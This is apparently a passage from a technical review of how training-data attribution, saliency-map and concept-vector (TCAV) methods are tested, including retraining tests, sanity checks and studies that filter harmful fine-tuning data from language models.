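The linear datamodeling score is computed by deleting many training examples at once. The analyst draws random subsets of the training data, for instance half the examples each time, and trains at least one network on each subset. She predicts the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets.

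Removing half the data changes the output much more than removing one example, so noise matters less. If the outputs vary as much between subsets as between runs on the same subset, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.71 with one network per subset and 0.91 with five. But adding up scores assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is missing. In the three-point example, the influence scores rank the three subsets of size two perfectly. For the subsets of size one, they predict that training on 1 alone gives the lowest test loss, but training on 2 alone does. The correlation falls to 0.5. A method can therefore have a high leave-one-out correlation and a lower linear datamodeling score, or the reverse.

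In a remove-and-retrain test, the analyst deletes the highest-ranked training points together, for example the top 500 X-rays, retrains the network, and checks whether the behaviour weakens. The analyst compares the result with a network trained without 500 random X-rays, because removing data can change a network whichever points are removed. The effect can be large enough to detect with a few retrainings, but detecting small differences between two ranking methods still requires several seeds (random starting points for training).

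This measure gives little information about the order of the 500 or about the rest of the list. A ranking full of irrelevant X-rays can pass if it also includes enough important ones. Redundant data can also make an accurate ranking fail. If the engineer deletes 100 tagged X-rays and several hundred remain, the network will probably still learn to rely on the hospital tag.

Researchers can reduce the noise by fixing the seed and the order of the training examples, or by continuing from the trained network instead of starting again, but both choices narrow the question. Retraining with a fixed seed tests predictions about only one run. Continued training can't undo what the network already learned from the deleted example, which is the warm-start gap that Bae and colleagues described.

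### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang's influence estimates matched the results of retraining well for a small convolutional network with 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) tested whether this held for other networks. They started with a dataset of 150 iris flowers and networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian.

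For a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Approximating the Hessian made little further difference, so most of the error came from the influence formula itself. Deeper networks had higher loss curvature and a larger gap between the predicted and actual parameter shifts. In a deeper network, stronger weight decay reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

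Correlations were mostly lower for larger networks. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network, 0.51 for LeNet (an early digit classifier) and 0.22 for ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 0.69 for LeNet and 0.36 for ResNet50. Weight decay didn't always help, as the CIFAR-10 correlation for VGG13, another image classifier, was 0.63 with it and 0.73 without it.

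The choice of examples mattered as much as the choice of network. For one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test digit. The estimates were also much more accurate for the 100 training digits with the highest influence scores than for digits further down the list. Retraining only for the top of the list will therefore overstate the accuracy of the whole ranking.

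Basu, Pope and Feizi also ran this test on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. They took the 50 most influential training photographs for each of two test photographs, deleted them one at a time, and continued training for two more passes through the data. The correlations between the estimated and actual changes in loss were very low. But when they continued training for the same two passes without deleting anything, the loss on one of the test photographs fell by 0.679. Deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million would probably have a far smaller effect, so this test can't show whether the influence estimates were accurate. Basu, Pope and Feizi suggested deleting groups of photographs instead.

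Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times in each setting. They found no significant effect of depth or width, although weight decay still helped, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. Their replication was not exact, because they computed influence using only the last layer and retrained only that layer. Their results suggest that the steady decline on the iris data was at least partly due to chance, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that depth has no effect.

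The two groups had similar results on larger datasets. Epifano and colleagues found that the correlation dropped sharply as networks grew and was significant only for a small network trained on digits. They attributed this to flaws in the test. In one example, the predicted and actual changes had nearly the same shape for an iris network but differed greatly for a digit network, yet both networks had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly for the iris network but jumped around for the digit network, which suggests that the digit network's parameters had left the minimum that the influence formula describes.

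Basu, Pope and Feizi had anticipated part of this objection by comparing continued training with training from scratch. They found that the two gave similar correlations, but they tested only moderately sized models, not ImageNet models. Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the test is flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. By the same reasoning, the test can't show that the explanations of large networks are accurate.

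### Predicting one training run

One way to reduce the noise is to measure a training example's effect only within the run that produced the network. Deng and colleagues do this with a measure they call trajectory-specific leave-one-out. They leave the example out of a single update step, repeat all the other steps with the same examples and learning rates, and compare the final test losses. They found that the remaining randomness, which comes from rounding and the graphics processors, is small.

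They used this measure to compare SGD-influence, which assumes plain gradient descent, with their version for the AdamW training procedure. These are some of the Spearman correlations for networks trained with AdamW:

| Network and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
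| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right update rule always helped, but for the digit network the learning rate mattered more. Both methods treat each training step as approximately linear. The resulting error grows with the size of the step and accumulates over later steps, so the estimates are worst for examples seen early in a run with a high learning rate. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates this error from the original run alone. Its values correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an analyst could use it to flag unreliable scores.

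The best correlations therefore come from runs that changed the network slowly. The measure is also narrower than the engineer's question. She wants to know what would have happened if an X-ray had been missing from all of training, which usually involves several passes through the data.

Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC "near-optimal" in the title of their 2025 paper. MAGIC computes an exact derivative, which avoids the errors from approximating the Hessian or skipping checkpoints, but it still extrapolates from a tiny change in a training point's weight to the point's full deletion. Like SGD-influence, it predicts the result of a particular run, so a high score on a retraining test doesn't mean that it can predict what happens with a different seed. The distributional view of Mlodozeniec and colleagues addresses how results vary across seeds.

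### Many documents for one fact

Yu and colleagues added data instead of removing it, so they knew which documents should rank highest. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. No earlier training text contained these facts, so the fine-tuning documents were their only source. The researchers then asked the model about each fact in a new format. If $N$ documents stated the fact, they measured recall as the share of those documents that appeared among the $N$ highest-ranked.

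With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding distractors, which were documents in the same format as the test question but about an irrelevant function, cut TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On a harder task, where the model had to learn rules for sorting objects into queues, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

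The low recall shows that the rankings became much less useful for tracing a fact to its source, but the scores might still predict the effects of retraining well. Like the tagged X-rays, 50 documents that state the same fact may each have a tiny leave-one-out effect, so a perfect leave-one-out ranking could put them all near the middle of the list. Distractors may also influence the answer by teaching the model the format of the question.

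Much of the failure came from the usual score averaging over all the tokens in a document, when only a few of them carry the fact. Small gradients on well-learned tokens made this worse, and using the negative log-odds corrects for them. In one case, switching to the log-odds moved a document that stated the fact from rank 582 out of 1,000 to rank 1. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, GradDot had a recall of 0.01. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 0.30, using the log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

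Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds by retraining, using FTRACE-TREX, an existing set of factual questions. The log-odds improved the results of TRAK, EK-FAC and GradDot, by a factor of 4.9 in the best case. This is better evidence than recall alone that the log-odds make the scores more faithful, because recall can't distinguish documents that state a fact from documents the model learned it from.

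The keyword search BM25 did well throughout, because the name of each invented function appeared both in the question and in the documents about it. BM25 is a useful baseline because it ignores the model. If an attribution method finds no more of the right documents than BM25 does, the experiment provides no evidence that the gradients helped. But the comparison depends heavily on the test, because distinctive names favour keyword search, while methods that use the model have the advantage when the question and the evidence use different words.

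### Removing a property from the training text

Sindlinger and colleagues first removed data and then checked whether they could identify it from the rankings. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and trained one language model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property. For the ranking test, they kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they could be fairly confident that the removed sentences had made the difference.

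The models had GPT-2's design and training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which removes most of what the two sentences have in common. The researchers then counted how many of the top ten training sentences had the property.

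The table shows the accuracy of the two models trained on the largest corpus and the best precision among the top ten that any of the three influence methods reached. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy with and without the data | Best precision | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
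| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 30% | 100% |

Removing the data brought accuracy down to about chance or below in every case except existential "there". The second model still answered 91 percent of the "there" questions correctly, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. The 86 percent precision therefore comes from the small share of questions where the filtering made a difference.

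Every sentence BM25 returned contained a reflexive, but this task is easy for BM25. The two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one keyword score from the other leaves little more than a search for "himself". The task is harder for the influence methods because they use gradients that also reflect the rest of the sentence. Their precision for reflexives was considerably higher in models trained on less text.

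An analyst often has only the model's output, without a matching wrong answer whose influence scores can be subtracted, so Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. These rankings were fairly similar to those based on the difference for existential "there", word order and facts, but the contrast was essential for reflexives and words such as "anymore".

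#### Facts

The researchers tested facts with questions such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. They removed every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that name was very common. They ran the test on the 5.6-billion-token corpus and on Wikipedia, and considered only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times.

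Removing the sentences had little effect. The share of facts the model knew fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent on the general corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on Wikipedia. Some facts became easier, because removing "Warsaw" also removed a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia counted as known with the sentences and unknown without them.

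For these facts, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences on the general corpus, and 26 percent on Wikipedia, mentioned both names. BM25 did worse than the best influence method, but scoring by contrast put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves a search for "France", which finds any sentence about France. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

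#### What else was in the top ten

Most of the other sentences in the grammar rankings were still relevant, so a precision of 30 percent doesn't mean an error rate of 70 percent. For "the boy hurt himself", a training sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For "I'm not playing anymore", the lists included sentences with only a negation or only a word such as "anymore". But Sindlinger and colleagues judged relevance by the words in the sentences. They didn't retrain the model without these related sentences, so we don't know whether those sentences helped it learn the rule.

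The rankings for facts were harder to defend. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Some of these may have taught the model which answers are common. About 22 percent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think these fragments rank highly because scaling every gradient to length 1 gave a single name more weight in a very short sentence. Other sentences contained the right relation with the wrong answer, such as "capital of" in a sentence about Germany.

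#### Does a better Hessian help?

K-FAC found the most sentences with the property for all four grammar questions, TrackStar did best on facts, and a version of GradDot with gradients scaled to length 1 did worst throughout. This agrees with a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, that study, *Better Hessians Matter*, found a smaller approximation error for K-FAC and EK-FAC than for scores without a Hessian.

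The benefit seems to shrink as the approximations improve. On a smaller sample, EK-FAC had an average precision of 56.1 percent over the four grammar properties, compared with 55.9 percent for K-FAC applied in the same way and 54.1 percent for a version of K-FAC that needs less compute. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues in which, for fine-tuned models, EK-FAC often did no better than using no Hessian at all. A better estimate of the curvature can only bring a score closer to the influence formula, which may be a poor predictor of what happens on retraining.

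The experiment used one seed and small models, and the rankings covered a sample of five million sentences plus, for facts, the sentences that supported each one. Even so, it supports the conclusion that influence methods put relevant sentences near the top far more reliably when the property is a recognisable pattern in the text than when it is a fact about the world.

### Ranking by a concept

The contrast needs a right and a wrong answer, which doesn't suit broad behaviours such as flattery or malice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine the two methods that this comparison has so far kept apart. They take a direction $v$ in a layer's activation space that stands for the behaviour, much like a CAV, and replace the test loss in the influence formula with the activation along that direction:

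$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Apart from a constant factor, this estimates how deleting the training example $z$ would change the strength of the concept in the model's activations for a test text. If the engineer already suspected the hospital tag, she could use the same formula with a CAV for the tag. She could then rank training X-rays by their effect on how strongly the network represents the tag, instead of their effect on the loss for one X-ray.

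#### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on four datasets. Half the responses in each dataset were harmful or wrong, containing extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. A second language model rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

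They ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the trait, then fine-tuned again without the highest-ranked examples and, separately, without the lowest-ranked ones. Removing the top examples reduced the evil score in every setting, and training only on the top examples usually raised it. Fine-tuning on the full insecure-code dataset gave a score of about 1, while fine-tuning on a subset chosen by influence gave a score around ten times as high. Concept Influence separated the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. The results were broadly similar for a second model, Llama 3.1-8B, and when the trait was flattery instead of evil.

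This is a remove-and-retrain test, so it supports the ranking of large groups of examples, not of individual ones. It also relies on the second model's outputs.

One example suggests why a concept direction helps. A model answered a test question about revenge by discussing weapons, but it also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic, using features from another language model. Ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave the most to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. When they removed whole groups and retrained the model, the groups chosen by Concept Influence again had the larger effect on the evil score.

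#### Cheaper approximations

The formula becomes much cheaper to compute if the analyst drops the Hessian and also ignores how changing the parameters affects the activations. What remains is the inner product of $v$ with the gradient of the training loss at the chosen layer. Kowal and colleagues connect this to two simpler scores. Projection difference runs the model on a training prompt and compares two responses, the one in the training data, $y$, and the one the model writes itself, $y'$:

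$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

The vector filter scores a training example using only $v \cdot a(x,y)$, which measures how strongly the example shows the concept. It does not account for the model's own response. If the model would have written an equally evil response anyway, training on the example may teach it little, but the example still gets a high score.

| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
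|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the last two methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. The faster scores often did as well as influence functions when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with extreme opinions and evil. They became much less reliable on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, so a method that measures resemblance can't easily link it to malicious behaviour.

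On real data, the vector filter did best and used the least compute. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations that volunteers wrote for an open-source assistant, 2 to 3 percent of which were toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, which leaves a model closer to its starting point, and all these evil scores are very low on a scale of 100.

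### Do the methods agree?

Scores from influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four harmful datasets, and less on the medical one. Concept Influence agreed more closely with the two scores that use the same direction and take little compute. Kowal and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods measure different kinds of influence.

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) made a broader comparison of 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. They divided the methods into four families by the information they use: gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They compared the full rankings and the similarities between documents that each ranking is based on.

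Methods within a family represented documents in very similar ways but agreed only moderately on the rankings. Agreement between families was low and varied with the task, but it was fairly stable across models. Shared words and the format of the prompts seemed to account for some of the agreement between families.

Agreement can't replace retraining, because two methods may share the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative. If the scores of two methods have correlations of $p$ and $q$ with the true effects, their correlation with each other must be at least:

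$$pq - \sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}$$

Two methods that each correlate at 0.9 with retraining must correlate at 0.62 or more with each other. Low agreement therefore means at least one is inaccurate, provided that both estimate the same thing. If each correlates at only 0.7 with retraining, they need not agree at all.

Earlier studies had nevertheless found that methods from different families do about equally well on practical tasks, such as finding the documents that state a fact. Schoenegger and Roth tested a possible reason by checking whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. They suggest that methods can agree on many such pairs while disagreeing about the ranking of the whole training set. Choosing data for fine-tuning may require only agreement on pairs, so a method that needs little compute can be a good substitute there. An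 engineer who wants to know which X-rays led the network to use the tag can't rely on that agreement, and would need to retrain the network without the suspected X-rays to find out.

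## Stability and randomization tests

Stability and randomization tests need much less computation than retraining tests, which have no clean equivalent for heatmaps and concept scores. In a stability test, researchers change something that should not matter, such as the random photographs used to train a CAV, and check whether the explanation stays the same. In a randomization test, they destroy what the network learned, for instance by replacing its weights with random numbers, and check whether the explanation changes.

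Failing a stability or randomization test counts against a method, but passing one proves little by itself. A method that always returned the same outline of the hand would be perfectly stable, and one that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass any randomization test. A method can also pass both tests and be completely wrong, because reporting every gradient with its sign reversed would do exactly as well as reporting the gradient itself.

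### Heatmaps from random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used randomization to test heatmaps, which they call saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They did this for Inception-v3 and for smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothes.

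Another test used new networks, trained on shuffled labels until they reproduced more than 95 percent of those labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM averages the gradient over each feature map of the last convolutional layer, weights each map by its average, and adds the maps into one coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by guided backpropagation's, failed in the same way. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed but still gave positive credit to most of the digit, so an analyst could easily mistake them for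 a sensible explanation.

Integrated gradients maps of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the pixels' credits were scrambled almost at once. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. Suppose a four-pixel image is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the baseline is black. If the average gradient is (3, −1, 2, −1) for the trained network and (−2, 1, −1, 2) for a random one, the credits are (0, 0, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 2). The signs are reversed, but a heatmap that shows only magnitudes is dark on the left and bright on the right in both cases.

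Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network. They show how this resemblance can arise in a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that pattern changes at an edge but stays constant across a uniform area. Therefore, on the bone-age X-rays, guided backpropagation would probably outline the white letters "MGH" whether or not the network used them.

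### The dispute over the test

Sundararajan and Taly, who helped invent integrated gradients, objected to an early version of this work, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their reply, *A Note about* (2018), labels each map with the sum of its credits, which approximates the difference in class score between the image and a black one. Rescaling a map's brightness for display hides that sum. They also showed that integrated gradients passes the randomization test if the comparison keeps the signs of the credits. The later paper reports correlations with and without signs, and the disagreement is now mostly about whether to judge the numbers or the picture a person sees.

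Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures of the randomization test to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct heatmap of a trained network should highlight it, and a random network's heatmap may do so too. Similar maps are then not evidence about the quality of the method. They designed tasks where the correct heatmap differs from what a random network's heatmap would highlight. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

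Yona and Greenfeld mostly present example maps, so their evidence is less systematic than the correlations they challenge. The maps do show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network learned. But an analyst with an ordinary classifier still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network learned anything. The tagged X-rays are more like the custom tasks, because each contains both a hand and a tag, and a randomization test on the X-rays would be more informative than one on digits.

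Another objection is that the randomization test can favor methods that do worse on other tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and recorded how fast the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this blurring test than the gradient and integrated gradients, although it does much worse under randomization. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the neurons layer by layer, back to the pixels, also did much better on the blurring test. The researchers, several of whom had helped invent LRP, concede that blurring also produces unrealistic images.

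One reason they give for the conflict is that noise improves the randomization score. When two maps have the same average and spread, the usual similarity measure is roughly their correlation, and unrelated noise has a correlation of zero, the best possible result on this test. If half the variance in each map is independent noise, the correlation can't exceed 0.5 even when the rest of the map is identical. Gradients are noisy, so they have an advantage on this test that is unrelated to faithfulness.

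The other reason is that randomizing some layers leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can, random or not. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a random neuron receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and the large ones are at least ten times the size of the small ones. When the large ones make a positive contribution, the small ones exceed it at most about 3 percent of the time. In ResNet-34, skip connections also copy activations past the random layer. The scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should stay similar too.

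These arguments are convincing for networks with a few randomized layers. They explain less about why guided backpropagation's maps stayed largely the same after every learned weight was randomized. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect on a method's explanations, not to rank the methods that pass.

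*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists weight randomization as a measure of faithfulness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a supplementary check and notes Binder and colleagues' objections. It reports that after the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 were randomized, the maps from its own SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Those layers turn features into class scores, so an unchanged map can show which features the network detects but says little about why it chose one class over another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

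### Same output, different explanation

To test the stability of heatmaps, Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the network so that its output stayed the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) recounts that some methods fail this test.

Suppose one hospital stores white pixels as 1 and black as 0, while another stores white as 0 and black as −1, and its network corrects for this in the first layer. The two networks have the same outputs and gradients for every X-ray. But multiplying the gradient by the input assigns attribution to the white letters "MGH" at the first hospital and only to the black background at the second. Integrated gradients maps also differ in this way if the baseline is always an array of zeros, because zero means white at the second hospital. They agree if both hospitals use a black image as the baseline.

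The same idea applies inside a network. Doubling one neuron's activation and halving the weights that receive it leaves the network's output unchanged but can change a concept score. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the gradient of the class score is (1, 1), and the CAV from a linear classifier is (1, −0.5). The sensitivity is their dot product, 0.5. Doubling the first neuron's activation changes the gradient to (0.5, 1). The CAV from a classifier with the same boundary becomes (0.5, −0.5), so the sensitivity becomes −0.25. If the original CAV was instead a difference of means, it becomes (2, −0.5) and the sensitivity stays at 0.5. This is another reason to prefer the difference of means.

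Deliberately chosen changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can also alter both heatmaps and concept scores.

### One concept, different layers

Because the analyst chooses the layer, a reliable concept score should not depend much on that choice. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, ask whether CAVs from two layers can mean the same thing. They call two CAVs consistent if adding each one at its own layer has the same effect for every image:

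$$f(a_1 + v_1) = f(a_1) + v_2$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network between the two layers. They prove that, for a smooth $f$, this requires $f$ to be linear except for a component that repeats exactly along $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a trained network. For example, with a single ReLU, adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at 0, so no single $v_2$ fits both images.

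To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers created Elements, a dataset of artificial images containing several small objects. They control each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and define classes such as "striped triangles". An accurate network has to use the concepts that define each class, so the researchers know roughly what the TCAV scores should be.

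A concept's measured effect on a class can change from layer to layer, which an analyst who tests a single layer would not notice. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" raised the class score at one layer and lowered it at the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer. In ResNet50, stripes counted in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but made no clear difference earlier. Counting only significant scores, the layers split evenly for just 5.5 percent of the pairs of concept and class in Elements and 2.1 percent in ImageNet. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority for 23 percent of the pairs in Elements and 14 percent in ImageNet.

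### Entangled concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Elements that differed only in how colour and shape were paired. When every combination was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs were somewhat similar, and when all triangles were red and nothing else was, they were nearly identical. CAVs for different colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

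In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of the class definition. Nicolson and colleagues call the score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, including those with other colours. But this accuracy doesn't show that the network ignored red. Red was a reliable sign of a triangle in the training data, so the network could have used it as extra evidence without needing it. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the class score would show whether it did.

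A CAV can also depend on position. A convolutional layer keeps its activations in a grid that roughly matches the image, so the analyst can compute the length of the CAV at each point of the grid. When all the concept images had stripes on the left, the CAV was close to zero on the right. Such a CAV tests for stripes on the left, whatever its label. If every example of the hospital tag had the letters in the top left corner, the score might not reveal that a network relies on tags in the bottom right. Nicolson and colleagues also used this dependence to test for concepts at particular positions. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often scored no better than chance.

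They recommend testing several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and mapping a CAV's length across the image. They tried these checks on a ResNet50 trained to detect melanoma, using medical concepts such as irregular streaks and possible shortcuts such as a ruler in the picture. Classifiers recognised the medical concepts with only 50–65 percent accuracy when the non-concept set was random skin images. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75 percent.

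The TCAV scores for many medical concepts agreed across layers and matched what a dermatologist would expect. But with the expert-labelled set, the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this is because opposites shared the same non-concept images. Sharing these images can make even unrelated CAVs similar. If the means of three groups of activations are equally far apart, the vectors from one mean to the other two form an angle of 60 degrees, so the two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if their concepts have nothing in common. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. The agreement across layers was therefore not evidence that the scores measured the labelled concepts.

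The CAVs for the ruler were accurate, but the ruler counted in favour of melanoma at one layer and against it at another, so the test could not show whether the network relied on the ruler.

### The choice of probe dataset

The probe dataset is the set of concept and non-concept examples used to compute a CAV. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, and the explanations differed greatly. An explanation based on one collection may therefore not hold outside it.

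They also found that many concepts in these collections are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises a bedroom more easily than an object in it, the network may not be using the object at all, so they recommend explaining classes only with concepts that are easy to learn. In their studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts, but some methods use hundreds or thousands. This limit matters less for a single TCAV score than for methods that describe a prediction with many concepts.

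A disagreement between two collections may not show which one is right. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing a concept that the network could not have learned to rely on. They trained VGG16 on skin images without a certain microscope artefact, then pasted the artefact into the images they used to compute the explanations. They varied only how often it appeared with melanoma, raising the correlation from 0.30 to 0.94. The artefact's correct importance was zero throughout, but its CAV scores stayed high and fluctuated.

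In a test with a different network and a timestamp as the artefact, the classifier's CAV gave the timestamp between 0.5 and 11 percent of the total importance, depending on the images. A version based on covariances, like PatternCAV, stayed at about 9 percent. An equal share among the 18 concepts and classes would have been 5.6 percent. The covariance version was stable but consistently wrong. A rival method proposed by Rane and colleagues, which takes all the concepts into account together, gave both artefacts less than 1 percent. They chose the tests to show its advantage, but the CAV scores fail these tests whether or not the rival method works.

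### Retraining the network from another seed

A CAV can also change when the network changes. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 10-second stretches of 84 day-long electrocardiograms. They tested three concepts at three depths in the network, using 200 CAVs for each combination. They built the CAVs from stretches without fibrillation so that the CAVs wouldn't just separate fibrillation from normal rhythm. They then repeated everything on four more networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data.

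| Concept | Depth | Networks with a significant positive effect | With a significant negative effect | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | Reversal |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | Inconclusive |
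| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | Reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | Replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | Reversal |

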